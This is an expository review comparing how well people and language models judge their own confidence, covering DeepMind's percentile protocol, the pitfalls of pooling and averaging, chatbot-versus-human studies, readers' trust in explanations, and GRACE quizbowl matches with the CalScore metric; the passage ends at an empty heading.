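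The best comparison for deciding whether to use a model is with what people would do without it. A health chatbot might be better calibrated than patients but worse calibrated than doctors. The first result matters to someone deciding at home whether a symptom is serious, and the second to a hospital considering the chatbot for diagnosis. In both cases, the people in the study should have their usual resources, such as a search engine or a colleague.

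### A place in the distribution, or a single standard

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's proposal for comparing AI systems with people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The proposal divides these abilities into ten. One is metacognition, which covers a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Confidence calibration is part of the monitoring.

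The protocol has three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should check them.
2. A large sample of people attempts the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
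3. Researchers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each ability.

A system above the median on all ten abilities does at least as well as half the sample on each ability, while a system at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in the sample.

A percentile is more informative than a comparison of averages because people's calibration varies so much. In a survey by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, only about one in five respondents had an average confidence within 5 points of their accuracy. Overconfident respondents outnumbered underconfident ones by almost five to one. A model that was overconfident by 5 points on the same questions would do better than roughly 80% of these people, even though a 5-point error is not small.

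The percentile for metacognition would cover more than calibration, however. Burnell and colleagues' list of monitoring abilities also includes noticing errors, judging how well one has learned something and remembering where information came from. Besides monitoring, metacognition includes self-knowledge and control. If researchers average all these, a badly overconfident system could still get a high score for metacognition, so anyone interested in calibration needs a separate result for it.

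Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with invented systems and say that good tests of metacognition are scarce. To encourage new ones, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of five abilities, including metacognition. The announcement describes how entrants could try their tests on leading models but doesn't mention trying them on people. An entry with no human results would still need the second stage of the protocol before it could be used to give a model a percentile.

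In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead use a single standard, "a well-educated adult". They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as that adult's. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people, give ten abilities equal weight and combine the results into a percentage, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. These percentages measure progress towards the standard, not the share of people a model outperforms.

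For calibration, a single well-educated adult is a vague standard. The eight researchers in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study were surely well educated, and their underconfidence ranged from less than half a point to 12 points. A model underconfident by 6 points would be better calibrated than some of them and worse than others. Burnell and colleagues' method would show where in that range the model fell.

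### Giving people and models the same test

Most published human baselines, which are people's results on tests meant for models, leave out information that readers need. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 of 101 reports on tests that use images gave a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use.

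Some of these requirements are stricter when measuring calibration. People and models should answer the same questions, because a change in difficulty can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. Both also need the same instructions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked the trained group and the researchers to be as well calibrated as possible, but didn't ask the untrained group, so the request may explain part of the difference between the groups.

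The people and the model have to report their confidence as probabilities on the same scale. An intern who gives a rating of 6.3 isn't claiming to be right 63% of the time, so you can't calculate overconfidence from such ratings. The scale's lowest value also matters, because if it is 50%, a person who would have said 30% has to choose a higher number and will look more confident than they are.

Incentives can change what people report. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Sieber in which students gave probabilities for the four options in each exam question, under a proper scoring rule. Students whose score didn't count towards their grade put 100% on one option for 77% of the questions, while those whose score counted did so for 90%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that raising the stakes doesn't automatically make people more cautious. If people earn money according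 to their scores, the model's prompt should at least explain the scoring rule.

The people and the model should have the same time and tools as far as possible. A one-minute limit per question affects a person much more than a model, so researchers should report it even if they can't give the model an equivalent. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test no longer measures memory when the system has a search engine, and that people should have the same tools as the system.

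A comparison needs enough people and enough questions per person. A sample of eight people is too small to show whether a model is at the 99th percentile. Less obviously, asking each person too few questions makes people look worse calibrated than they are. If a perfectly calibrated person says 70% on 50 questions, the share they get right will differ from 70% by about 5 points on average, through chance alone. The average difference is only about half a point for a perfectly calibrated model that says 70% on 5,000 questions, so the model would outrank most such people without being any better calibrated. To avoid this, researchers can score the model on sets of 50 questions, as they do the people.

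Even 100 questions may be too few to measure one person's calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who says 20% when 35% would be right, and 80% when 70% would be right. On a 100-question test, this person had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

### How group averages mislead

Pooling many people's answers gives more data, but one person's underconfidence can cancel out another's overconfidence. Suppose two people answer the same questions, always with 80% confidence, and one gets 95% right while the other gets 65%. Each is off by 15 points, but 80% of their pooled answers are right, so the reliability diagram looks perfect and the ECE is zero. A model with an ECE of 5 points would look worse than the pair, although it is better calibrated than either person.

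Individual errors also partly cancelled out in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained group. The group was underconfident by 3 points on average, but ten people were underconfident and five were overconfident, ranging from 12 points under to 5 points over. Researchers should therefore calculate the size of each person's error and report the average and the spread. For the pair who both say 80%, the average individual error is 15 points.

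Averaging people's confidence on each question causes a different problem, which is that the average is usually underconfident. Suppose five people answer a two-option question. Each has a 70% chance of being right and says so, and their errors are independent. If all five choose the same answer, their average confidence in it is 70%. But five people are much more likely to agree because they are all right than because they are all wrong. If neither option was more likely to begin with, the probability that the shared answer is right is

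$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5 + 0.3^5} \approx 0.986.$$

The average is also too low when the five people disagree, because in the table a person who is 70% confident in the other answer counts as 30% confident in the majority's answer.

| Split | How often it happens | Average confidence in the majority answer | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 70% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 62% | 93% |
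| 3 to 2 | 44% | 54% | 70% |

Over many questions, the majority is right 84% of the time, but the crowd's average confidence is 60%. The crowd is therefore underconfident by 24 points, although all five members are perfectly calibrated. Averaging can also hide strong overconfidence. If all five members were 90% confident but still right 70% of the time, each would be overconfident by 20 points, but the crowd's average confidence would be 70%, 14 points below its 84% accuracy.

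The more independent the people are, the further the average should be raised. If all five got their answer from the same article, their agreement adds no information and 70% is correct. Most real groups are only partly independent, so no fixed correction works for all of them. A model that is better calibrated than a crowd's average may still be worse calibrated than most of the people in the crowd, so a study that reports a "human" score has to specify whether it comes from individuals or a crowd.

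### Why repeated runs are not individuals

Researchers often run a model several times on the same questions because its answers vary. The runs all come from the same training and have the same gaps in knowledge, so they tend to repeat the same mistakes. People who learned their facts from different sources make more varied mistakes, so ten runs aren't equivalent to ten participants. If five runs each give the same answer with 70% confidence, their agreement doesn't justify 98.6% confidence, because the calculation that gives that figure requires independent errors.

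Burnell and colleagues treat the variation between runs as noise in the measurement of one system. Repeating the test reduces that noise, much as testing one person several times would if they forgot their answers in between. It provides much less new information than the number of answers suggests. With k runs on each question, and a correlation of ρ between whether one run is right and whether another is, N answers are worth about

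$$\frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten runs on 100 questions give 1,000 answers, but if the correlation is 0.9, they are worth only about 110. A confidence interval that treats all 1,000 as independent will be about a third as wide as it should be.

Researchers can't treat variation between runs of one model as equivalent to variation between people. A study that tests one model ten times and 500 people once each can show where that model falls among those people. To support a claim about language models in general, researchers need to test many models, and several models from one company may share so much training data that they amount to fewer independent samples than the number tested.

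## Ordinary people and chatbots on the same tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave the same five tasks to free chatbots and to American adults recruited online. People and chatbots rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. The average miss below is the absolute difference between that estimate and the true score, averaged over people or over runs of a chatbot.

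### Football and the Oscars

In late 2023, 502 people each predicted the winners of one week's American football games, with about 50 people taking part each week. They got 60.6% right and estimated their accuracy at 58.7%, so as a group they were underconfident by about 2 points. The average person's estimate was off by 15.7 points, but overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out across the group. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, and its estimates were off by 9.4 points on average. Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%, and its estimates were off by 11.2 points on average, which was not significantly better than people's.

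ChatGPT didn't need much self-knowledge to estimate its own accuracy better than people did. A week has only 12 to 16 games, so even someone who knew their long-run accuracy exactly would miss by about 10 points through luck. ChatGPT gave almost the same estimate every week (a standard deviation of 2 points), while people's estimates varied widely (17 points). If everyone had estimated 60%, they would also have missed by about 10 points. ChatGPT may have had a good idea of how predictable football is but no idea how well it had done in a particular week.

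Predicting Oscar winners gave similar results. In March 2024, 106 people picked winners in nine categories with five nominees each. On average, they got 3.7 right and estimated 4.3, and their estimates were off by 1.7. ChatGPT got 5.2 right and estimated 5.8, and its estimates were off by 1.3, which was not significantly better than people's. Gemini, Bard's successor, got 6.1 right and estimated 6.1, and its average error of 0.8 was significantly better than people's. Each chatbot did the task 15 times, but always with the same nine categories, so one surprise winner could have changed the result of every run.

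### The drawing game

The third task was a game like Pictionary. People had 15 seconds to guess what each hand-drawn sketch showed. After five practice sketches with feedback, they predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed those 20 without feedback and estimated their score. A total of 164 people played, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash played 30 times each.

| Player | Right, of 20 | Predicted | Estimated afterwards | Average miss before | Average miss after |
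|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 |

ChatGPT was as good as people at the game and better at predicting its score, but its estimate was much less accurate after it had played. Gemini raised its estimate from 10 to 14 after playing, even though it had recognized almost nothing.

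Cash and colleagues explain this by how answering feels. People can judge how they did from the task itself, such as how messy a sketch is, and from the circumstances, such as a time limit. They can also remember how quickly a word came to mind or how uncomfortable a guess felt. Cash and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no such feelings and so learns nothing about its performance by playing.

Their last two studies test this explanation well, because the researchers also asked for estimates before and after the task. In early 2025, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. Another 110 answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. Every question had two options and was designed to be hard or impossible to look up. Four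 chatbots did each task 100 times.

| Answerer | Right | Predicted | Estimated afterwards | Average miss before | Average miss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia, 22 questions** | | | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
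| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| **University, 30 questions** | | | | | |
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

Both Claude models improved on trivia, but people did not. On the university questions, Haiku improved again, and people's improvement fell just short of statistical significance. People's estimates on the trivia fell to 9.7, when pure guessing would give 11, so whatever they drew on misled them. This counts against defending the felt-experience account by saying that people were mostly guessing at the trivia and so had no experience of knowing to draw on.

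A simpler explanation, which requires no knowledge of how the round went, is that each answerer tends to revise its estimate in one direction. People and Haiku lowered their estimates after every task, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. Lowering an estimate helps if it was too high and hurts if it was too low. This explanation fits the direction of all 13 changes in the two tables. For example, Sonnet's first estimate on trivia was well below its true score, so raising it helped. On the university questions, its first estimate was almost exactly right, so raising it made it too high.

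The habit doesn't fully explain why people improved at the drawing game, because their average estimate fell by only 0.2 while their average miss fell by 0.6. Their estimates also became less extreme, which reduces the average miss even if nobody learns anything about their own score. If people had learned how well they did, their estimates should have tracked their scores much better afterwards, but the paper's statistics imply that the correlation rose only from about 0.30 to 0.37, which could easily be chance. The drawing game is therefore weak evidence that people learn from answering.

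ChatGPT's estimate may also have jumped from 13 to 16 because it averaged its 20 confidence figures, which were still in the conversation when it estimated its score. If it had said about 80% for each guess, averaging would have given 16. In that case, the problem would be overconfidence about single guesses. Comparing each run's estimate with its own confidence figures would test this explanation. Gemini's estimate fits a broader finding in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) that models' confidence responds less to task difficulty than people's does.

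Other research is divided on whether models have any equivalent of the felt experience. Kumaran and colleagues found an assessment of the answer inside Gemma before anyone asked for one, so answering leaves information that a model could use. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether differences in confidence between 20 leading models matched differences in their performance. The relationship collapsed, however, once the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed. This suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question appears to be for models in general, which fits Cash and colleagues' view that chatbots rely on cues in the task.

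### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A chatbot that badly misjudges its total score can still know which of its answers are doubtful. Cash and colleagues measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. These figures pool all the answers from each group:

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
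| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Drawings | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| University | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Discrimination was poor on most tasks but fairly good on drawings, even for Gemini, whose calibration there was terrible. However, Gemini's discrimination score of 0.74 is based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600. People and ChatGPT tended to be confident about the same words in the drawing game (a correlation of 0.88), perhaps because unclear sketches made both less confident.

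Pooling answers before calculating AUROC puts people at a disadvantage. A cautious person may give 60% confidence to their right answers while a bold one gives 80% to their wrong ones, which lowers the pooled score even if each person is always more confident in their own right answers than in their wrong ones. Runs of one chatbot use the confidence scale in much the same way, so pooling lowers their score less. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each person and run, then averaged the results, people scored higher than ChatGPT on drawings (0.83 against 0.77) and higher than both Claude models on the university questions (0.57 against 0.53). People still scored lower than ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet on trivia.

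Across all the tasks, the chatbots' average miss was smaller than people's in 13 comparisons, about the same in four and larger in seven. These 24 comparisons are not independent, because many use the same runs twice, before and after the task. The two Claude models did better than people in all eight of their comparisons, though one of the differences was only marginally significant.

### How far the results reach

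The football result is based on nine runs of ChatGPT and ten of Bard. Later studies used more runs, but repeated runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to different people, and here the difference favours the chatbots. Sonnet's trivia scores varied about half as much from run to run as people's did from person to person. A steadier score is easier to predict, so Sonnet could have a smaller average gap between its predicted and actual scores without being any better at judging its own performance.

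People and chatbots also worked under different conditions. In the football task, people read about each game in turn, while the chatbots received past results as a spreadsheet. In the drawing game, people had a time limit. People also earned small bonuses for right answers and accurate estimates. Cash and colleagues add that they compared average people with the best models, since companies don't release their worst models.

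The chatbots ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all are now old. A newer comparison is less favourable to models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same two-choice French questions that people had answered in an earlier study. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.57 for the models and 0.71 for people. The models' token probabilities did about as well as people's confidence, so much of the models' shortfall was in the confidence they stated. In a separate task, the models made a low or high bet on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. Most of the models tested answered without reasoning first, and many were small, so the leading chatbots may do better.

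Two studies of programming tasks show how newer models respond to experience, although neither tested people. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its code worked and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and told it the result of each attempt. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious in general, much like the people who lowered their estimates after every round, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. Every model, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still expected to succeed more than half the time.

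*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made before and after attempts at 100 harder programming tasks. A second copy of the model made the estimates, so the comparison tests only whether seeing the work, rather than doing it, improves the estimates.

| Model | Tasks solved | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | After, when asked to look for bugs |
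|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | 20 points |

After the work was done, overconfidence rose slightly for GPT and fell for the other two, so models don't always become more overconfident after a task, even though ChatGPT and Gemini did in the drawing game. Asking the models to find bugs helped all three, which suggests that the wording of the final question matters a lot. The chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested might have given lower estimates of their scores if asked how many guesses were wrong.

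Models may also be gaining some insight into their own decisions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o was not.

### People as readers of a chatbot's confidence

Most users never see a confidence figure, so they have to judge from the text whether an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions, and each model wrote an explanation of its answer. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers, reading the question and the model's explanation and then estimating the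 probability that the answer was right.

The researchers compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. They measured this confidence as the token probability of the chosen letter for exam questions and as P(True) for trivia. Each cell gives the ECE in points, then the AUROC.

| Model | Internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
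|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4, 0.75 | 26.4, 0.59 | 15.0, 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4, 0.75 | 29.1, 0.60 | 22.5, 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1, 0.78 | 16.5, 0.59 | 11.1, 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. Readers of the exam answers also trusted the models too much. Part of that overconfidence may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted to cover all levels of model confidence, which made the selection harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full set. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would look overconfident on such a selection, but this doesn't explain why readers did so poorly at telling right answers from wrong ones.

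Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, the models wrote long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Confidence rose with length, but AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences, with no sign of a real difference. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training may encourage models to write long explanations, since people who rate chatbot answers tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

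Steyvers and colleagues propose matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. In their second experiment, each explanation said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its actual confidence, and readers trusted the model more when the wording was more confident. The researchers then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers did better on these for all three models, as the last column of the table shows.

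The researchers simulated this result using existing judgments rather than testing new readers. They also chose the cut-offs between the three phrases using the same data, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should. But for GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gave an ECE of 20.3 and an AUROC of 0.65, still clearly better than with ordinary explanations.

Better judgment of the model's answers didn't lead participants to give better answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one, so matched wording is most useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert. People who considered themselves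 knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers in it.

Using a chatbot may also increase trust in it. In a planning task described in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who asked an AI for advice became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. Participants chose whether to ask, so the advice may not have caused the difference.

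In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters liken sampling a model repeatedly to one theory of human confidence, which holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. But people's confidence is thought to come from re-examining the information behind a decision, and Steyvers and Peters suggest that a model may not do this unless prompted. Kumaran and colleagues' later results on Gemma are evidence against that suggestion, at least for single answers.

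Steyvers and Peters also report that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's. If someone says that a false claim is "probably true", the listener has to judge how sure the speaker is, regardless of what the listener believes. A model's own belief about the claim affects this judgment more than a person's does.

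## Trivia experts and models on adversarial questions

Competitive quiz players practice judging what they know in every match, whereas the adults in Cash and colleagues' study had no special practice at it. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) pitted teams of quiz players against language models on 243 adversarial questions, which writers had revised until a model tended to get them wrong. They played quizbowl, an academic team quiz in which teams show their confidence by how early they interrupt the question rather than by stating a probability.

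### Interrupting as a measure of confidence

A quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that all lead to the same answer, ordered from obscure to easy. A moderator reads it aloud, and either team can buzz at any point to stop the reading and answer. A team earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 5 for a wrong one. After a wrong answer, the moderator reads on for the other team.

If a team had to buzz now or never, its expected score from buzzing would be 10p − 5(1 − p), where p is its probability of being right. That is positive whenever p is above one third. But a team can also wait for the next clue, which will usually raise p, though the opponents may answer first. To do well, a team has to know a lot and also recognize when it knows enough to buzz.

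The answer to one GRACE question is Van Gogh's self-portraits. The question begins with Diemut Strebe, who used genetic samples from a man's great-great-grandnephew to clone a certain feature (an ear, not yet named). It next mentions a print called *Geishas in a Landscape*. GPT-4o buzzed there with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The moderator then read clues about a portrait on the back of *The Potato Peeler*, a swirling blue-green background and a portrait dedicated to Gauguin that shows a man with a red beard. The human team buzzed at the words "a Dutch artist" and answered correctly for 10 points.

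Sung and colleagues use this question to illustrate GPT-4o's poorer calibration. GPT-4o buzzed too early, but the human team's timing is harder to interpret. Once GPT-4o had used up its chance, the human team had no competition and therefore no reason to buzz before it was certain. Timing is a good measure of confidence only while both teams can still answer. A right answer also ends the question, so there is no record of when the other team would have buzzed.

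### How the writers made the questions hard

Six writers and ten editors, all with quizbowl experience, produced the questions. As they worked, they saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence, and when it would be confident enough to buzz. Sung and colleagues told them to keep its guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses.

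In a question whose answer is "three", one clue originally said that this number of characters appears in the name of a Chinese classic. GPT-3.5 answered correctly, so the writer reworked the opening. The final version mentions a children's textbook that begins with the idea that people are born good. Its last clue is the number of kingdoms in the title of a Luo Guanzhong novel. The editors checked that every clue was accurate and unambiguous, and the writers drew on their experience to make sure most people could answer by the end.

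In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) had already asked people to write questions that would fool a quiz system but not human players. Their writers also saw the system's predictions as they worked. Sung and colleagues wrote new questions because the older set, TrickMe, had become too easy and they wanted to target confidence as well as accuracy. The table shows how often GPT-4 guessed correctly as it saw more of each question.

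| Share of the clues seen | TrickMe | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 7% |
| 40% | 66% | 24% |
| 60% | 82% | 31% |
| 80% | 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 94% | 52% |

Selecting questions that a model fails tends to make models look overconfident, and here the question writers were also looking for confident mistakes. They did not select questions against people in this way. The questions were tuned against GPT-3.5 alone, so they may be especially hard for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which come from the same company. Models from other companies did no better, but they were generally weaker, so the results can't show how much the tuning mattered.

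### The matches

Seventeen human teams played 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or Mistral 7B. Because the models couldn't listen and buzz in real time, the researchers had each model guess beforehand from the first clue, the first two clues and so on. They then found the point where its confidence first passed a fixed threshold. During the match, a buzz sounded at that point and the moderator announced the model's guess.

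GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed wrongly substantially more often than the human teams, and all three models were overconfident early in the questions, when they had little information. Among the top quarter of human teams, the rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice the best model's. But the researchers had ranked the teams by correct buzzes, so the top quarter was bound to look good on this measure.

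The models did better in the final scores. QANTA, the project that ran the matches, reports on its results page, *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, that GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 games, GPT-4 won 9 of 18 and Mistral won 3 of 20. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, GPT-4o won all four of its games, while the human teams' records ranged from 5.5 wins in seven games to none.

GPT-4o also had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject, while GPT-4 had a worse ratio in every subject. The GPT-4o result is hard to reconcile with Sung and colleagues' summary that models buzzed correctly less often than people and incorrectly more often. Sung and colleagues also note that strong teams, but not weaker ones, beat the best models by a wide margin.

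Several players called GPT-4 "too aggressive", and one said the models knew a lot but were bad at judging how well they knew it. Asked about a writer who had travelled to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while people correctly said Alice Walker. When the correct answer was Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". No player gave an answer so far from the right one.

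Models did best when the clues contained names closely tied to the answer, such as the neighbourhood of Midwood when the answer was Brooklyn. They did worst when several answers seemed plausible, or when the clues described something without naming it, such as a piece of music by Ravel. People did best on literature, which was the worst or second-worst subject for every model.

### Separating confidence from knowledge

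The matches record only the answers teams chose to give, so they can't show how often a team knew the answer but stayed silent. So Sung and colleagues also surveyed 15 players on 35 to 40 questions each. After every clue, the players wrote their best guess and whether they would buzz.

For most of the question, the best models were more accurate than the bottom three quarters of these players, but the players were better at choosing when to buzz. When their guess was right, players buzzed more than half the time over most of the question, while models buzzed less than 45% of the time. When their guess was wrong, players were usually less likely to buzz than models, and GPT-4 was the most likely of the models to buzz.

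This is the best evidence in GRACE that people judged their own answers better than the models did. Changing GPT-4's threshold for buzzing could not have given it both of the players' advantages, because a stricter threshold would have made it buzz less often on right guesses as well as wrong ones, and a looser threshold would have made it buzz more often on both.

The evidence depends on how Sung and colleagues measured the models' confidence. They used token probabilities, which they consider reliable here because the answers are only three or four words long. The GPT models buzzed only when the probability passed about 97% (95% for Mistral). But even a short answer can have several wordings, as "Canberra" did, and this could explain some of the cases where a model had the right answer but didn't buzz. It can't explain why models buzzed with wrong answers, because splitting the probability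 between wordings only lowers the measured confidence.

The thresholds could explain some of the wrong buzzes. The researchers set them in advance using a 2023 quizbowl event in which experts played against ChatGPT on ordinary questions, and chose the values that gave a model the best chance of answering correctly before an average player. But a threshold that works on ordinary questions will be too low on questions designed to draw confident mistakes. Players could become more cautious after a few such questions, while the models' thresholds stayed the same.

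Fifteen players is also a very small sample. The researchers split them into a top and a bottom half for this analysis, so each curve is based on only seven or eight people. They kept the survey small because guessing after every clue was tedious, and one player called it "remarkably hard". They worried that bored players would give poor answers, so they collected most of their human data in tournaments instead. Tournaments also let them recruit players practiced at judging their own knowledge and check that people could answer the questions.

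The survey also suggested that people became more likely to buzz on correct guesses as they heard more clues, while models became less likely to. Sung and colleagues conclude that extra clues make people, but not models, more confident. A simpler explanation is that the analysis stopped counting a question once the player or model had buzzed. The questions a model was most confident about dropped out early, leaving those where its confidence had stayed below the threshold for buzzing.

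### How CalScore works

GRACE also introduced a measure called CalScore, which penalizes a model most for confident mistakes made before people know the answer. Sung and colleagues' reason is that people are least likely to catch a mistake at that stage. For each clue t, let g_t be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. Let c_t be its confidence and h_t the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. With T clues, the score for a question is

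$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t\right).$$

The function r converts the average credit, which runs from −1 to 1, to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r(x) = \frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function r is almost a straight line, with r(−1) = 0, r(0) = 0.5 and r(1) = 1. Lower CalScores are better, and the score for a set of questions is the average over the set. Without the factor 1 − h_t, the score is what Sung and colleagues call the unadjusted calibration error.

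Their worked example is a question about George Orwell. The shares of human teams below are the ones implied by their figures.

| Clue | Guess | Confidence | Teams already right | Unadjusted credit | Adjusted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born Eric Arthur Blair | Dickens | 30% | 10% | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Known for dystopian themes | Lorca | 10% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Coined "doublethink" | Marx | 70% | 50% | −0.70 | −0.35 |
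| Wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984* | Orwell | 90% | 90% | +0.90 | +0.09 |

The unadjusted credits average −0.05, which gives an error of 0.53. The adjusted ones average about −0.15, which gives a CalScore of 0.58. (The paper gets 0.18 for this example, because it adds the credits instead of averaging them and then reports r instead of 1 − r.)

Sung and colleagues calculated these scores for six models, including three that didn't play in the matches. These are the results for stated confidence:

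| Model | ECE | Brier score | Unadjusted error | CalScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.259 | 0.274 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.601 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.392 | 0.373 | 0.685 | 0.719 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.570 | 0.490 | 0.739 | 0.803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.693 | 0.623 | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.784 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.881 |

The ECE and Brier columns show that the models' stated confidence was unreliable on these questions. Anyone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, and all six models did worse. The table has no row for people because players only buzzed or stayed silent and never gave a probability.

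### What CalScore rewards

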